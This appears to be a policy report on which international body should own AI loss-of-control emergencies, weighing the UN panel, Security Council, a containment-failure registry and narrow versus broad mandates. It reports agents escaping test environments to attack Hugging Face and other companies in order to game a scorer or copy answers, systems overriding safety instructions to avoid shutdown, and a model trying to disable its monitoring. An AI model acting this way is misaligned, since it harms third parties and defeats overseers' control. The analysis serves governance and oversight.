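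The network could act as a provider of last resort, lending experts and tests to a government that had none. Developers, cloud companies and the states where the machines are located would remain responsible for containment.

Accountability is the weakest point. Each institute answers to its own ministry, and the Network has no director to dismiss and no superior body to demand an explanation. The members could commission an independent review after every level 4 incident and publish it within a fixed period. If the review found that one institute had held back a warning, the others could expose the failure and perhaps take the desk away from it, but only its own government could do more.

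## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue as possible owners

The Network has ten members, and no higher body can demand an explanation when it fails. The UN Panel, by contrast, reports to the General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states have a vote, but it cannot test a model or make a company hand over its logs. The Global Dialogue, in which governments discuss the Panel's findings, meets for no more than two days a year.

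### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly set out the powers of both bodies in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Secretary-General fills the Panel by publishing an open call, choosing 40 candidates and recommending them to the General Assembly, which appoints them for three years. He must balance expertise, regions and gender, and give "due consideration" to people whom governments have nominated. At most two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and continue to do so if appointed. Members serve in a personal capacity, so in principle no ministry can order them to stop publishing, as the White House did with the American centre. In February 2026,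 Guterres announced in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* that the first members were in place. According to Rudaw, the co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The Panel may write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, along with thematic briefs. It must work from "existing research", which excludes much of what an investigator does, such as interviewing staff or rerunning a model to see whether it repeats the behaviour. But the Panel can start a brief whenever it thinks one is necessary, without asking any government, and it can set up working groups as it likes.

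The resolution excludes military AI from the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, and negotiators tightened this exclusion during drafting. In the third draft (UN, 2025), the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. In the fourth, of July 2025, the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue are themselves "limited to the non-military domain", and the final text keeps this wording. It appears in the preamble, which guides interpretation and doesn't normally create duties, but a Panel that ignored it would face opposition from the states that had insisted on it. An agent that escaped from a defence ministry's project would be outside the Panel's remit, but it is unclear whether a commercial model that an army also uses would be.

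The resolution provides no new budget. The Secretary-General supports both bodies "within existing resources and mandates". States, companies and foundations can add voluntary contributions if these are made public, so AI developers may help fund the body that assesses their products.

The Dialogue has even less power than the Panel. It meets alongside another UN conference, alternately in Geneva and New York, and its two co-chairs write a summary. The resolution does not provide for any votes. The Dialogue's subjects include safe and trustworthy AI and human oversight, but also open-source software, cultural effects and the gap between rich and poor countries. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly's 82nd session,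 which opens in September 2027. The review is the first scheduled occasion on which states may change the mandate of the Panel or the Dialogue, though the Assembly could pass a new resolution at any time.

### A warning ten days before the attack

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Ten days later, agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems. The *Preliminary Report* warned above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It said there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as Rudaw reported, and cited laboratory cases in which systems had overridden their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also described a problem that any owner would face: governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence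 is clear it may be too late.

This was a good warning, but nobody had a duty to act on it. The report covered seven domains, including the economy, education, culture and child safety, so a minister's adviser could easily have read it without noticing that the pages on agents were urgent.

The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), Guterres said the meetings "must now give the world direction" and wanted countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. In his opening speech (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), he called the spread of AI an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent".

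The Dialogue's main achievement was broad attendance. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica (2026)). Their attendance matters for legitimacy because most of them will use frontier models they had no part in building. But the Dialogue is unsuited to handling emergencies. It closed four days before the attack and will not meet again until May 2027.

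The Global Dialogue could still help an owner by agreeing on a definition of an AI incident and a severity scale. If the co-chairs' "common understandings" included both, a much larger group than the Network would have accepted them, and no state would need to ratify anything.

### The September brief

The Panel responded to the Hugging Face incident with a brief, published on 21 September, about two months after the incident became public. That is quick for a scientific review but far too slow for an emergency. The WHO took only about two days to declare an emergency over Ebola in May 2026.

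The Panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, on METR's investigation and on wider research. This was proper under its mandate to analyse existing research, but the companies largely determined what the Panel could know. If OpenAI had published nothing and refused METR access, the brief would have relied mostly on Hugging Face's account.

Some press coverage misdescribed the brief. dpa-AFX ran a headline saying the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had called for stronger safeguards. The Panel says it reviewed approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options for decision-makers, "rather than issuing recommendations". It didn't estimate how likely severe loss of control was, or when it might happen. It noted that stopping these agents does not prove that people will be able to control more capable ones.

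The mistake is easy to understand, because two days later the Panel's co-chair, Bengio, called on the UN Security Council to require licences for frontier AI developers (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). He also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He was free to say this as an individual, but an ambassador who heard him would have had trouble separating his opinions from the Panel's findings. A government that dislikes licensing now has a reason to distrust the Panel's next brief.

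Because the panel is barred from making recommendations, its forty members, who come from every region, can agree within a few weeks on what happened. Agreeing on what governments should do might have taken them until the following spring. The drawback is that a government can read the options, choose none of them and never explain why.

### What the Security Council may do

The Security Council is the part of the UN that could compel states to act, because the UN Charter requires member states to carry out its decisions. It can impose measures when it finds a threat to international peace. Such a threat need not be military, and in 2014 the Council described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as one.

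The Security Council took up AI later than other parts of the UN, where diplomats had discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg. The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Its meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including possible loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

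France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting and argued that the issue fell within the Council's competence. Its case was mostly about misuse: AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, and the Council already deals with such weapons. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the session, went further a month later in an article, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Barrot, 2026). He wrote that models can act outside the limits their designers set, and that this alone makes them a real threat. He also wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their exercise, but METR's investigators had concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Even the minister who chaired the meeting got this wrong after the investigation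 was public, so the Council would need a reliable technical account before it decided anything.

Russia disputed the Council's role. Its mission said that Western countries dominate the Council and might impose their own approach at the expense of more inclusive specialised forums, according to the legal news agency RAPSI. In October its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Council that scientific advances threaten peace only in the wrong hands, according to a TASS report carried by Mosregtoday. He was speaking about military AI. Applied more widely, his principle would allow the Council to deal with misuse but not with loss of control, because a system that no one controls is not in the wrong hands.

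The United States wanted the Council to share good practice and leave regulation to governments. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI needed continuous improvement (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, objected to developing countries receiving norms "that they did not adequately participate in shaping" (The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*). Her complaint also applies to the Council, where ten of the fifteen seats rotate and most countries have no seat at any given time.

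The companies were more specific about reporting than most of the governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels to share information about threats, according to Xinhua. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted international mechanisms for reporting serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Incident reporting is the first function of a risk owner, and one of these requests came from the head of the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

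In practice the Council decides for itself what counts as a threat, so its legal authority is less of an obstacle than the veto. Russia, China and the United States are rivals, and each can block the Council from acting, so a victim should not rely on it as the owner. The Council makes more sense as a last resort. If a government refused to shut down a system that was harming other countries, only the Council could order it to, but it could not do so if that government was a permanent member or a close ally of one.

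### The call from Bridgetown

Guterres told the Bridgetown summit on 23 November that states should "develop within the next year" a framework for AI risk management that was "globally inclusive and principles-based" and "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News). At the close he announced a weaker call, which invited states to "begin discussions" on such a framework (allAfrica) and which governments could satisfy with a single meeting.

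The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage this alone. According to Xinhua, Guterres also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. Of the six functions, this would cover reporting and much of verification. It would not give anyone the role of declaring an emergency or leading the response, and Guterres didn't say who would do the independent oversight.

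When asked, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of sale. A small country could write this into its contracts without waiting for the UN. The switch would protect Barbados from a model that its own banks and ministries were using, but not from an agent attacking those banks from a data centre abroad.

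The call has no legal force. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes it as a political appeal without firm funding and reports no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and left out military AI. According to Global Issues, they expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend, but attending doesn't commit a government to anything. A Secretary-General can propose the framework and try to persuade governments to support it, but it becomes UN policy only if a government submits a draft resolution to the General Assembly and wins enough votes.

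Votes on AI have become harder to predict. In November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft was due to go before the full Assembly in December, according to the Russian technology site CNews. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presents the vote as a defeat for the West. The dispute was largely about sharing technology and preventing monopolies, so the result doesn't show how states would vote on emergencies. Fifteen months earlier, states had adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, but its supporters can no longer take such agreement for granted.

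Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that he said he would recommend that his successor pay special attention to the control of AI. The successor could let the call lapse without breaking any rule. A more willing one could work through the Panel, because the Secretary-General provides its secretariat and will recommend its next members when the first three-year terms end in early 2029. The successor could also use Article 99 of the Charter, which allows the Secretary-General to bring any matter that may threaten peace to the Security Council, possibly including an AI system that nobody can stop. Having a draft framework ready for the second Dialogue in May would leave governments six months before the deadline that Guterres suggested.

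A new Secretary-General may not push this very hard. A candidate needs the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto, and needs it again for a second term. This gives them a reason to avoid an early quarrel with the United States, and a framework without it would cover few of the leading developers.

### Could the Panel become an owner?

The first argument for the Panel is that its warnings would be harder to dismiss than the Network's, because the whole Assembly appointed its forty members, while the Network's members are mostly rich allies of the United States. When Dwan helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, some developing countries suspected that "safety" was a way of keeping the technology from them, much as they see the rules against nuclear proliferation. A warning from the Network would meet some of the same suspicion.

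The Panel can also move fast by UN standards. Within five months of July 2026 it had published its preliminary report and briefs on Hugging Face and on building AI capacity in poorer countries. Giving it new tasks would take only a General Assembly resolution. It could begin sooner by using its existing power to form working groups and keeping a few members ready to write about the next incident.

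The Panel, however, can do almost none of what an owner must do between the first report and the end of an emergency. It has no duty desk and no right to evidence. Its members have other jobs and serve as individuals, so they cannot instruct a ministry or send an engineer to help a victim. The General Assembly could change the Panel's mandate, but it still could not oblige a company in California to answer the Panel's questions. Making the Panel the owner without giving it the necessary staff and powers might be worse than having no owner, because governments would assume that somebody was dealing with the problem.

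Managing emergencies would also weaken the panel's independence. It would have to bargain with the government and the company concerned, often in confidence, and keep their goodwill for the next emergency. It would then have to assess how the emergency was handled, including its own part. A false alarm would hurt its standing as both a scientific body and an emergency manager. Governments can already nominate candidates, and they would care far more about who held the 40 seats if members could declare an emergency at a company worth a trillion dollars. Choosing members would then look more like an election than a search for experts.

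One body can both assess a risk and manage it, as the WHO does with outbreaks, but the WHO has thousands of employees, a treaty behind it and a Director-General whom states elect to take such decisions. Even so, outside panels had to review how it handled Ebola and COVID-19. If the UN Panel managed AI risk, someone would have to set up another panel to review it. On balance, the UN Panel is more useful as a reviewer.

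### Leaving the action to another body

In a division of labour, the Panel would assess and another body would act. The table applies this division to the six functions. The additions in the third column are proposals, and the last column draws on the arrangements discussed for the Network and for a protocol.

| Function | What the Panel does now | What the Assembly could add | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
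| Receive reports | Nothing | A copy of every serious report, without confidential details | The Network's incident desk |
| Verify them | Analyses what others have published | Access to logs after an incident, where the developer's home state allows it | AI safety institutes |
| Declare an emergency | Nothing | Advice from a small standby group within two days | A named official, under new terms of reference or a protocol |
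| Coordinate the response | Nothing | Nothing | A lead body and national cybersecurity teams |
| Fill gaps as a last resort | Nothing | Nothing | The Network for experts and tests; developers, cloud companies and states for containment |
| Answer for failure | Its co-chairs face questions from the Assembly up to twice a year | A published review of every declared emergency | The body that acted, which would have to reply |

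Climate policy is a warning about such divisions, since governments have accepted the IPCC's assessments since 1990 while emissions kept rising.

Aviation, one of the fields the Panel reviewed in September, has a better version. Countries keep accident investigators separate from the regulators who license aircraft, and the investigators look for causes rather than someone to punish. In the United States, the transport secretary must answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board in writing within 90 days, but may refuse it. The AI equivalent would need a small change to resolution 79/325, allowing the Panel to make recommendations only in its reviews of emergencies. States that fear a prescriptive Panel might accept that more easily than a general permission to give advice.

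Splitting the work risks delay, because the acting body may wait for the scientists while they wait for evidence. The rules should therefore let the responsible official act before the Panel advises, as Tedros did over Ebola in May 2026.

The July incident would have fitted this arrangement quite well. Hugging Face could have reported the breach to the Network's desk, and the institutes could have compared Hugging Face's logs with OpenAI's. The Panel's review would have come out in September, about when the brief did, but unlike with the brief, OpenAI's home government and the institutes would then have had until December to reply.

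## Narrow catastrophic-risk mandates and broad AI mandates

If the UN Panel only reviews emergencies, some other body has to handle them, and states must decide how much of AI that body should cover. A narrow mandate would be limited to catastrophic risk, or one part of it, such as AI systems that escape from tests. A broad mandate would add subjects like jobs, discrimination, children's safety and poorer countries' access to AI.

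A body with a narrow subject can still have strong powers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that states halt dangerous advances in AI while people keep using today's safe applications. Their agreement covers one danger but would need more authority over developers than any international AI body has now. In the Global Dialogue, by contrast, governments can discuss almost any civilian use of AI but cannot make decisions.

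### The case for and against centralisation

Most of the theory is about a related question, whether one international institution or many should govern AI. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) discuss it in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, where they define centralisation as the degree to which a single institution handles a set of issues. The set can be small, and they mention AI-enabled cyberwarfare and computing hardware as possible subjects for a central body.

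Their first argument for centralisation is that a central institution can have more political power. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without a central authority, treaties can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting substances with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and states took almost thirty years to agree on a correction. One institution is also cheaper than several because it needs only one secretariat and one group of experts, and governments and charities with little money have fewer meetings to attend.

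Cihon and colleagues argue, however, that central institutions take a long time to set up. In 1947, 19 countries agreed a 26 per cent tariff cut in eight months, but the trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree a 38 per cent cut. Talks on new technologies tend to be hardest when a few states have most of the technology and companies know more than governments, as with AI. Once set up, a central institution can be brittle, because lobbyists have only one body to win over and a public failure may discredit better proposals. Negotiators also have to choose between many members and strict rules. They weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement, for example, so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

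Two of their considerations, forum shopping and coordination, could favour either side. Forum shopping happens when several bodies deal with an issue and states take it to whichever suits them. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it out of a UN trade body over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also got their ban by leaving a slow forum for a new one. A central body makes coordination easier, though separate bodies sometimes coordinate without one.

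Cihon and colleagues concluded that the results of centralisation depend on the central body's design, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They rely on selected examples, and they concede that American support may explain some of the trade organisation's strength. For emergencies, though, their arguments mostly favour a narrow mandate. A body with sole authority over escaped AI systems would have much of the power of a central institution within that field, and states would not have to settle every other dispute about AI before founding it. The argument about cost favours a broad mandate, because small governments could not afford to follow a separate body for every AI problem.

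### Matching institutions to functions

Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, started from the work that needs doing. They took four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, making development and use safe, and managing geopolitical risks. For each, they asked which of eight functions it requires, such as setting standards, monitoring compliance or giving countries access to AI. They then grouped functions that support one another into four model institutions:

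- a commission that builds scientific consensus
- a governance organisation that sets standards, helps countries apply them and possibly monitors compliance
- a collaborative that gives countries access to frontier AI
- a project for research on AI safety

On their analysis, some objectives have very little in common. Spreading the technology requires scientific consensus and a way to distribute access, while harmonising regulation requires standards and help with applying them. A body would gain little from doing both. The two objectives might also conflict, because distributing powerful models can spread dangerous ones.

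The eight functions don't include emergency response, so the scheme doesn't directly settle where a risk owner belongs. But the same reasoning suggests keeping most of an owner's six functions together, because receiving reports, verifying them and declaring an emergency all require the same logs and mostly the same experts, while distributing AI to poor countries requires different people.

Ho and colleagues also identified a difficulty with narrow mandates. Billions of people use AI, so a governance organisation should concentrate on advanced systems that pose significant global risks. But a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next. A mandate covering only the newest models would stop applying to a dangerous one just as more people got hold of it. A mandate that depends on what a system did avoids this problem.

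### A registry of containment failures

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a very narrow mandate in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The letter had 499 signatures by 19 October, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

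The scientists made three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt strong containment, and at first keep such models disconnected from the internet (airgapped). Governments and experts should establish an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models more access than an airgap allows, and to record containment failures. Organisations must report security incidents involving such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

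Many incidents could have been recorded in the registry. InfoCom reports that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had breached real companies, because a partner had accidentally left the test environment connected to the internet. Two of the companies learned of the breach from Anthropic. Meta confirmed a similar case in August. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of its test environment and copied answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. Google said its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026). Researchers who want to compare these cases currently have to rely on what each company chose to disclose.

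The proposed body would clearly perform only the first of a risk owner's six functions, receiving reports. Its standards would help others to prevent incidents and verify them, but the scientists gave it no right to inspect logs or models. They did not ask it to declare emergencies, coordinate a response or fill gaps. They also did not say who would compel a company to report, or whom the body would answer to. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* attributes to the signatories a call for independent oversight and the argument that voluntary commitments are not enough, but neither is in the text they signed.

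Scientists had proposed a more ambitious body in September 2024, according to Fortune (2024). It would ensure that states adopted minimum safety measures, including model registration and "tripwires" (warning thresholds). Its eventual purpose was to prevent the development of models that endanger the world. The newer body would be easier to found, but it would have no duty to stop a catastrophe that it recorded.

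### Clarity, speed, expertise and accountability

A narrow mandate makes it easier to tell which cases belong to the body. An engineer can usually establish whether a model reached a system outside its test environment. If the body also dealt with unemployment and discrimination, it would have to decide what counted as an incident in those areas, and its duty officer might have to read hundreds of complaints before reaching one about an escaped agent. Lawyers would still have to define "cyber-capable" and "containment failure", which the scientists left undefined.

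The narrow subject also let people who disagree about the cause support the same remedy. The scientists wrote that one can see the incidents as evidence that alignment research is needed or as a lapse in ordinary security, and they asked for work on both. Yann LeCun, who attributes the incidents mainly to engineering, did not sign, but stronger containment is also consistent with his explanation.

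It is less certain that states would agree on a narrow mandate sooner. In 2025, some 200 experts called for international "red lines" on AI by 2026. They named dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and the manipulation of children, but demanded no concrete next steps, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The scientists' October 2026 request was far more precise. But neither group has got states to agree, so the contrast shows only that a narrow demand is easier to draft.

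States have agreed quickly on broad AI mandates that granted little power, such as the UN Panel's. A broad agenda can help negotiators because each government may find something in it to trade for. But the resulting duties are usually weak, as Cihon and colleagues would expect.

A narrow body is easier to staff, since it mainly needs security engineers and people who can read an agent's transcripts. A broad agency could recruit them too, but would have to protect their time from other work. The EU's AI Office has about 125 staff, and the EU has sent companies requests for information on subjects ranging from copyright to cybersecurity, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Splitting AI among many small bodies creates a similar problem, because they compete for the same few specialists.

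A narrow body is also easier to judge. Anyone could compare its registry with the breaches that companies and victims made public, and count the days each one took to appear in the registry. The head of a broad agency that missed a breakout could point to good work on bias or training. However, a narrow body could say that a case it missed was outside its mandate, an excuse that a broad one lacks.

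### What Ramos wants a broad body to do

Gabriela Ramos, the OECD's former chief of staff and G20 representative, objected in IPS Journal that the briefing at the Security Council's September 2026 meeting left out the social, economic and labour consequences of AI. She thinks these can be as serious as losing control of agents and are already affecting people. Her examples include algorithmic discrimination, young people's mental health and online violence against women. She also pointed out that, apart from government representatives, no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke.

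Ramos objects partly because attention is limited. A minister who spends a summit on escaped agents may have no time left for workers whose employers are replacing them. She is also concerned about power, and argues that a narrow focus on fixing the technology leaves alone the economic structures that made a few companies so rich. A containment registry would indeed do nothing about those structures.

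A broader mandate could also persuade more countries to take part. A government whose companies build no frontier models may consider a breakout remote, while jobs and access to AI are immediate concerns that a body dealing only with breakouts would not address. Russia's UN draft of November, for example, was largely about sharing technology. Ho and colleagues suggest giving access to AI or computing power to countries that accept safety rules, a reward that a purely narrow body could not offer.

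These are good reasons to do more about labour and inequality, but weaker reasons to give that work to the same body. The International Labour Organization and UNESCO already deal with parts of it, however inadequately, while no international body is responsible for an escaped AI agent. The Security Council's briefing omitted labour largely because the Council's mandate is peace and security, as Ramos recognises. A separate body for loss of control would not take work away from any existing body. Governments could also offer access and training in the same negotiation without asking the emergency staff to provide them.

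Ramos wants an international body designed around what it needs to do, with enough expertise and money. She also calls for mandatory risk registries, an emergency mechanism and an independent technical body. Her example of such a technical body is the one for the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, where a single country cannot block an assessment. Most of this would also suit a narrow mandate. Her examples of governments moving quickly, such as the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, were all responses to a single problem.

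### Several bodies, or existing law

*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) proposes distributing the functions of AI governance among several bodies. On the internet, one organisation develops technical standards, regional registries allocate numbers, and another body coordinates critical identifiers such as domain names. None of them runs the whole network. When the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, the first response was uncoordinated. Specialists then set up incident-response teams close to the networks they served, and in 1990 these teams founded a forum to exchange information across borders.

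He concludes from this that countries should first build their own ability to test AI and investigate incidents. International cooperation would then make the results comparable through common standards, accreditation of institutes and controlled access to models. He gives the example of a researcher in Nairobi who notices a language problem that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses. This approach would also make governments less dependent on companies for the evidence needed to regulate them.

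Komaitis is convincing about expertise, but his model does not specify who must act when none of the bodies does. Humanitarian aid had the same weakness before 2005. He acknowledges that the internet comparison is also weaker for AI because a few companies control most of the infrastructure, so local teams may find an attack and still be unable to stop it. His argument is strongest against a single agency for everything. Each internet organisation has a narrow job, and states could include a narrow emergency body in such a network if they also named it as the body to call when responsibility was unclear.

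Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, sees less need for new rules. Foo reports in *La responsable européenne des technologies estime que l'Union est «bien armée»* that she told Reuters in October that the EU's rules were quite sufficient to deal with rogue agents, and that the AI Act covers the whole life cycle of the most capable models. The Commission had sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. But Cakirtekin (2026) reports in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* that in August she called loss of control one of the most serious security risks and said international cooperation was needed.

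Her view has an advantage because the AI Act is binding and the scientists' body does not exist. But four members of the European Parliament say that current rules do not cover research, testing and development, according to The New Indian Express. The Commission replied that it can enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. That would cover an attack on a European hospital, but it is less clear whether it would cover a near miss at an American laboratory or an attack on a hospital in Kenya.

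Getting access to models is also a problem. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export orders, and one EU official admitted this could happen again. Existing law may be enough to make companies assess their risks in Europe, but it can't make one country's regulator responsible for other countries.

### How the Financial Action Task Force widened

A narrow mandate can widen over time, though its supporters often assume that it will stay narrow. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, is an example. The G7 founded it in 1989, and it concentrated at first on the proceeds of drug trafficking. Its members extended the standards to the proceeds of other serious crimes in 1996, to the financing of terrorism in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and to the financing of weapons of mass destruction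 in 2012. They added rules for cryptocurrency businesses in 2018 and 2019.

The Task Force therefore took on new subjects but largely kept its method. It still works mainly by setting rules for how banks and other businesses identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and by reviewing whether countries apply them. Each new subject involved following money, so the existing experts could be useful. The wider mandate also had drawbacks. Some governments used the standards on terrorist financing as a pretext to restrict charities, and in 2021 the Task Force began to study such unintended effects.

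An AI registry would probably face the same pressure. After a serious AI-assisted biological attack, governments would look for an existing body to put in charge, and the registry might be the only one with a duty desk. Accepting the new work could be sensible if it used the same logs and evaluators, but monitoring the labour market would require different expertise.

Cihon and colleagues list several ways to keep an institution adaptable, including periodic renegotiation, expansion by separate modules, and sunset clauses, which end a mandate on a set date unless members renew it. The Task Force had fixed-term mandates until 2019, but its work still widened. An end date therefore doesn't keep a mandate narrow, though it does force governments to review it. A more direct safeguard would be to require a formal decision and separate staff and money for each new subject, so that ministers could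 not leave the emergency desk to absorb the added work.

Some widening is desirable, as it was when states extended the health regulations beyond a fixed list of diseases after SARS.

### Cases a narrow mandate leaves out

The table applies the scientists' proposal to real and hypothetical cases. The answers are interpretations, because the scientists did not define a containment failure.

| Case | Would the proposed body record it? | Reason |
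|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack | Yes | Agents got out of a test environment and attacked another company |
| The Medicare breach | Probably | The agent had internet access for its task but used it to break into a server |
| A model tries to disable its monitoring and a safeguard stops it | Probably not | Containment worked |
| A criminal's agent keeps attacking after the criminal can no longer stop it | Doubtful | Nobody had tried to contain it, and the criminal is unlikely to report it |
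| Banks and hospitals hand over more decisions to AI every year | No | Each system does what its operator permits |

The omission of near misses is the easiest to fix. The body could record serious attempts as well as failures, and records of the attempts would show which safeguards had worked.

Misuse that becomes loss of control is harder to assign. Suppose a gang sends an agent to extort money from a hospital, and the agent copies itself to rented servers. Police arrest the gang a week later, but nobody can switch the copies off. The case starts as a crime, which police should lead on. After the arrests it is a loss of control, although the same software is still attacking the hospital. If the police and the AI body each had a mandate for half of the case, each might wait for the other to act.

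The mandate should therefore specify when the lead changes. A workable rule would be that police or security services lead while someone can direct or stop the system, and the AI body takes over technical coordination once they report that nobody can. If the AI body had received the first report, it would by then have had time to find out how the agent spreads.

No incident rule can catch gradual loss of control. A body that records breakouts could find none in a year when hospitals lost the staff who knew how to work without AI. This is the best argument for a broad mandate. Ramos warns that AI threatens to replace human judgment and agency and is eroding people's skills, which is close to what researchers mean by passive loss of control. Labour economists and health regulators would probably notice this loss before security engineers did. States could leave emergencies to a narrow body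 and give the periodic reviews of critical services to the UN Panel, whose remit already includes the economy and education.

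## Small groups of states or all states

An international body can rely only on its member states, however well its mandate is chosen. A small group of states, or club, can usually agree sooner than all the world's governments because fewer of them have to accept each sentence of an agreement. Its members can also share secrets, such as how an AI agent got past a particular safeguard, if they trust one another not to leak or misuse them. A universal body can't safely circulate such details, but it can claim to speak for everyone an AI catastrophe might harm, and it has members in the places developers might move to.

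It is hard for a company to move abroad entirely, but it can more easily move its computing. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a very large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that knowledge of how to build frontier systems is spreading, and that using a finished model takes much less computing than building one. A country with no AI developers could therefore host a dangerous system, and a club of states might have no one there to contact.

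A small membership doesn't guarantee trust. The Network has only ten members, and the White House still stopped the American member from publishing its assessments of models. A group's influence also depends more on which states belong than on how many.

### Who is inside each candidate

Nearly all the leading frontier developers are American or Chinese. The table also covers the UK, where Google DeepMind is based, and France, where Mistral is based.

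| Candidate | Who is inside | United States | China | UK and France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Yes | No | Both |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories: the EU, 15 of the Council's member states, Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the US; only the EU had ratified by late October 2026 | Signed only | No | The UK has only signed; France takes part through the EU |
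| Paris Call | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; the Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK | On neither list, though OpenAI signed | On neither list | France; the UK only on the Dutch list |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | 20 countries and the European Commission, at its launch | No | No | Neither |
| The UN | 193 member states | Yes | Yes | Both |

The UN covers every developer's home state, but its AI bodies impose no duties on those states. None of the five candidate bodies both includes the United States and China and imposes a duty to report incidents.

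If the Network's members had required developers to report, the rule would have covered every company behind the 2026 incidents described earlier except China's Moonshot AI. The same rule among the signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call would have covered none of these companies in its home country. This comparison probably understates China's importance, because Chinese companies may have disclosed less.

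### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre published the two-page *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with sufficient access. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has scientific expertise and evaluators it can trust. They also asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

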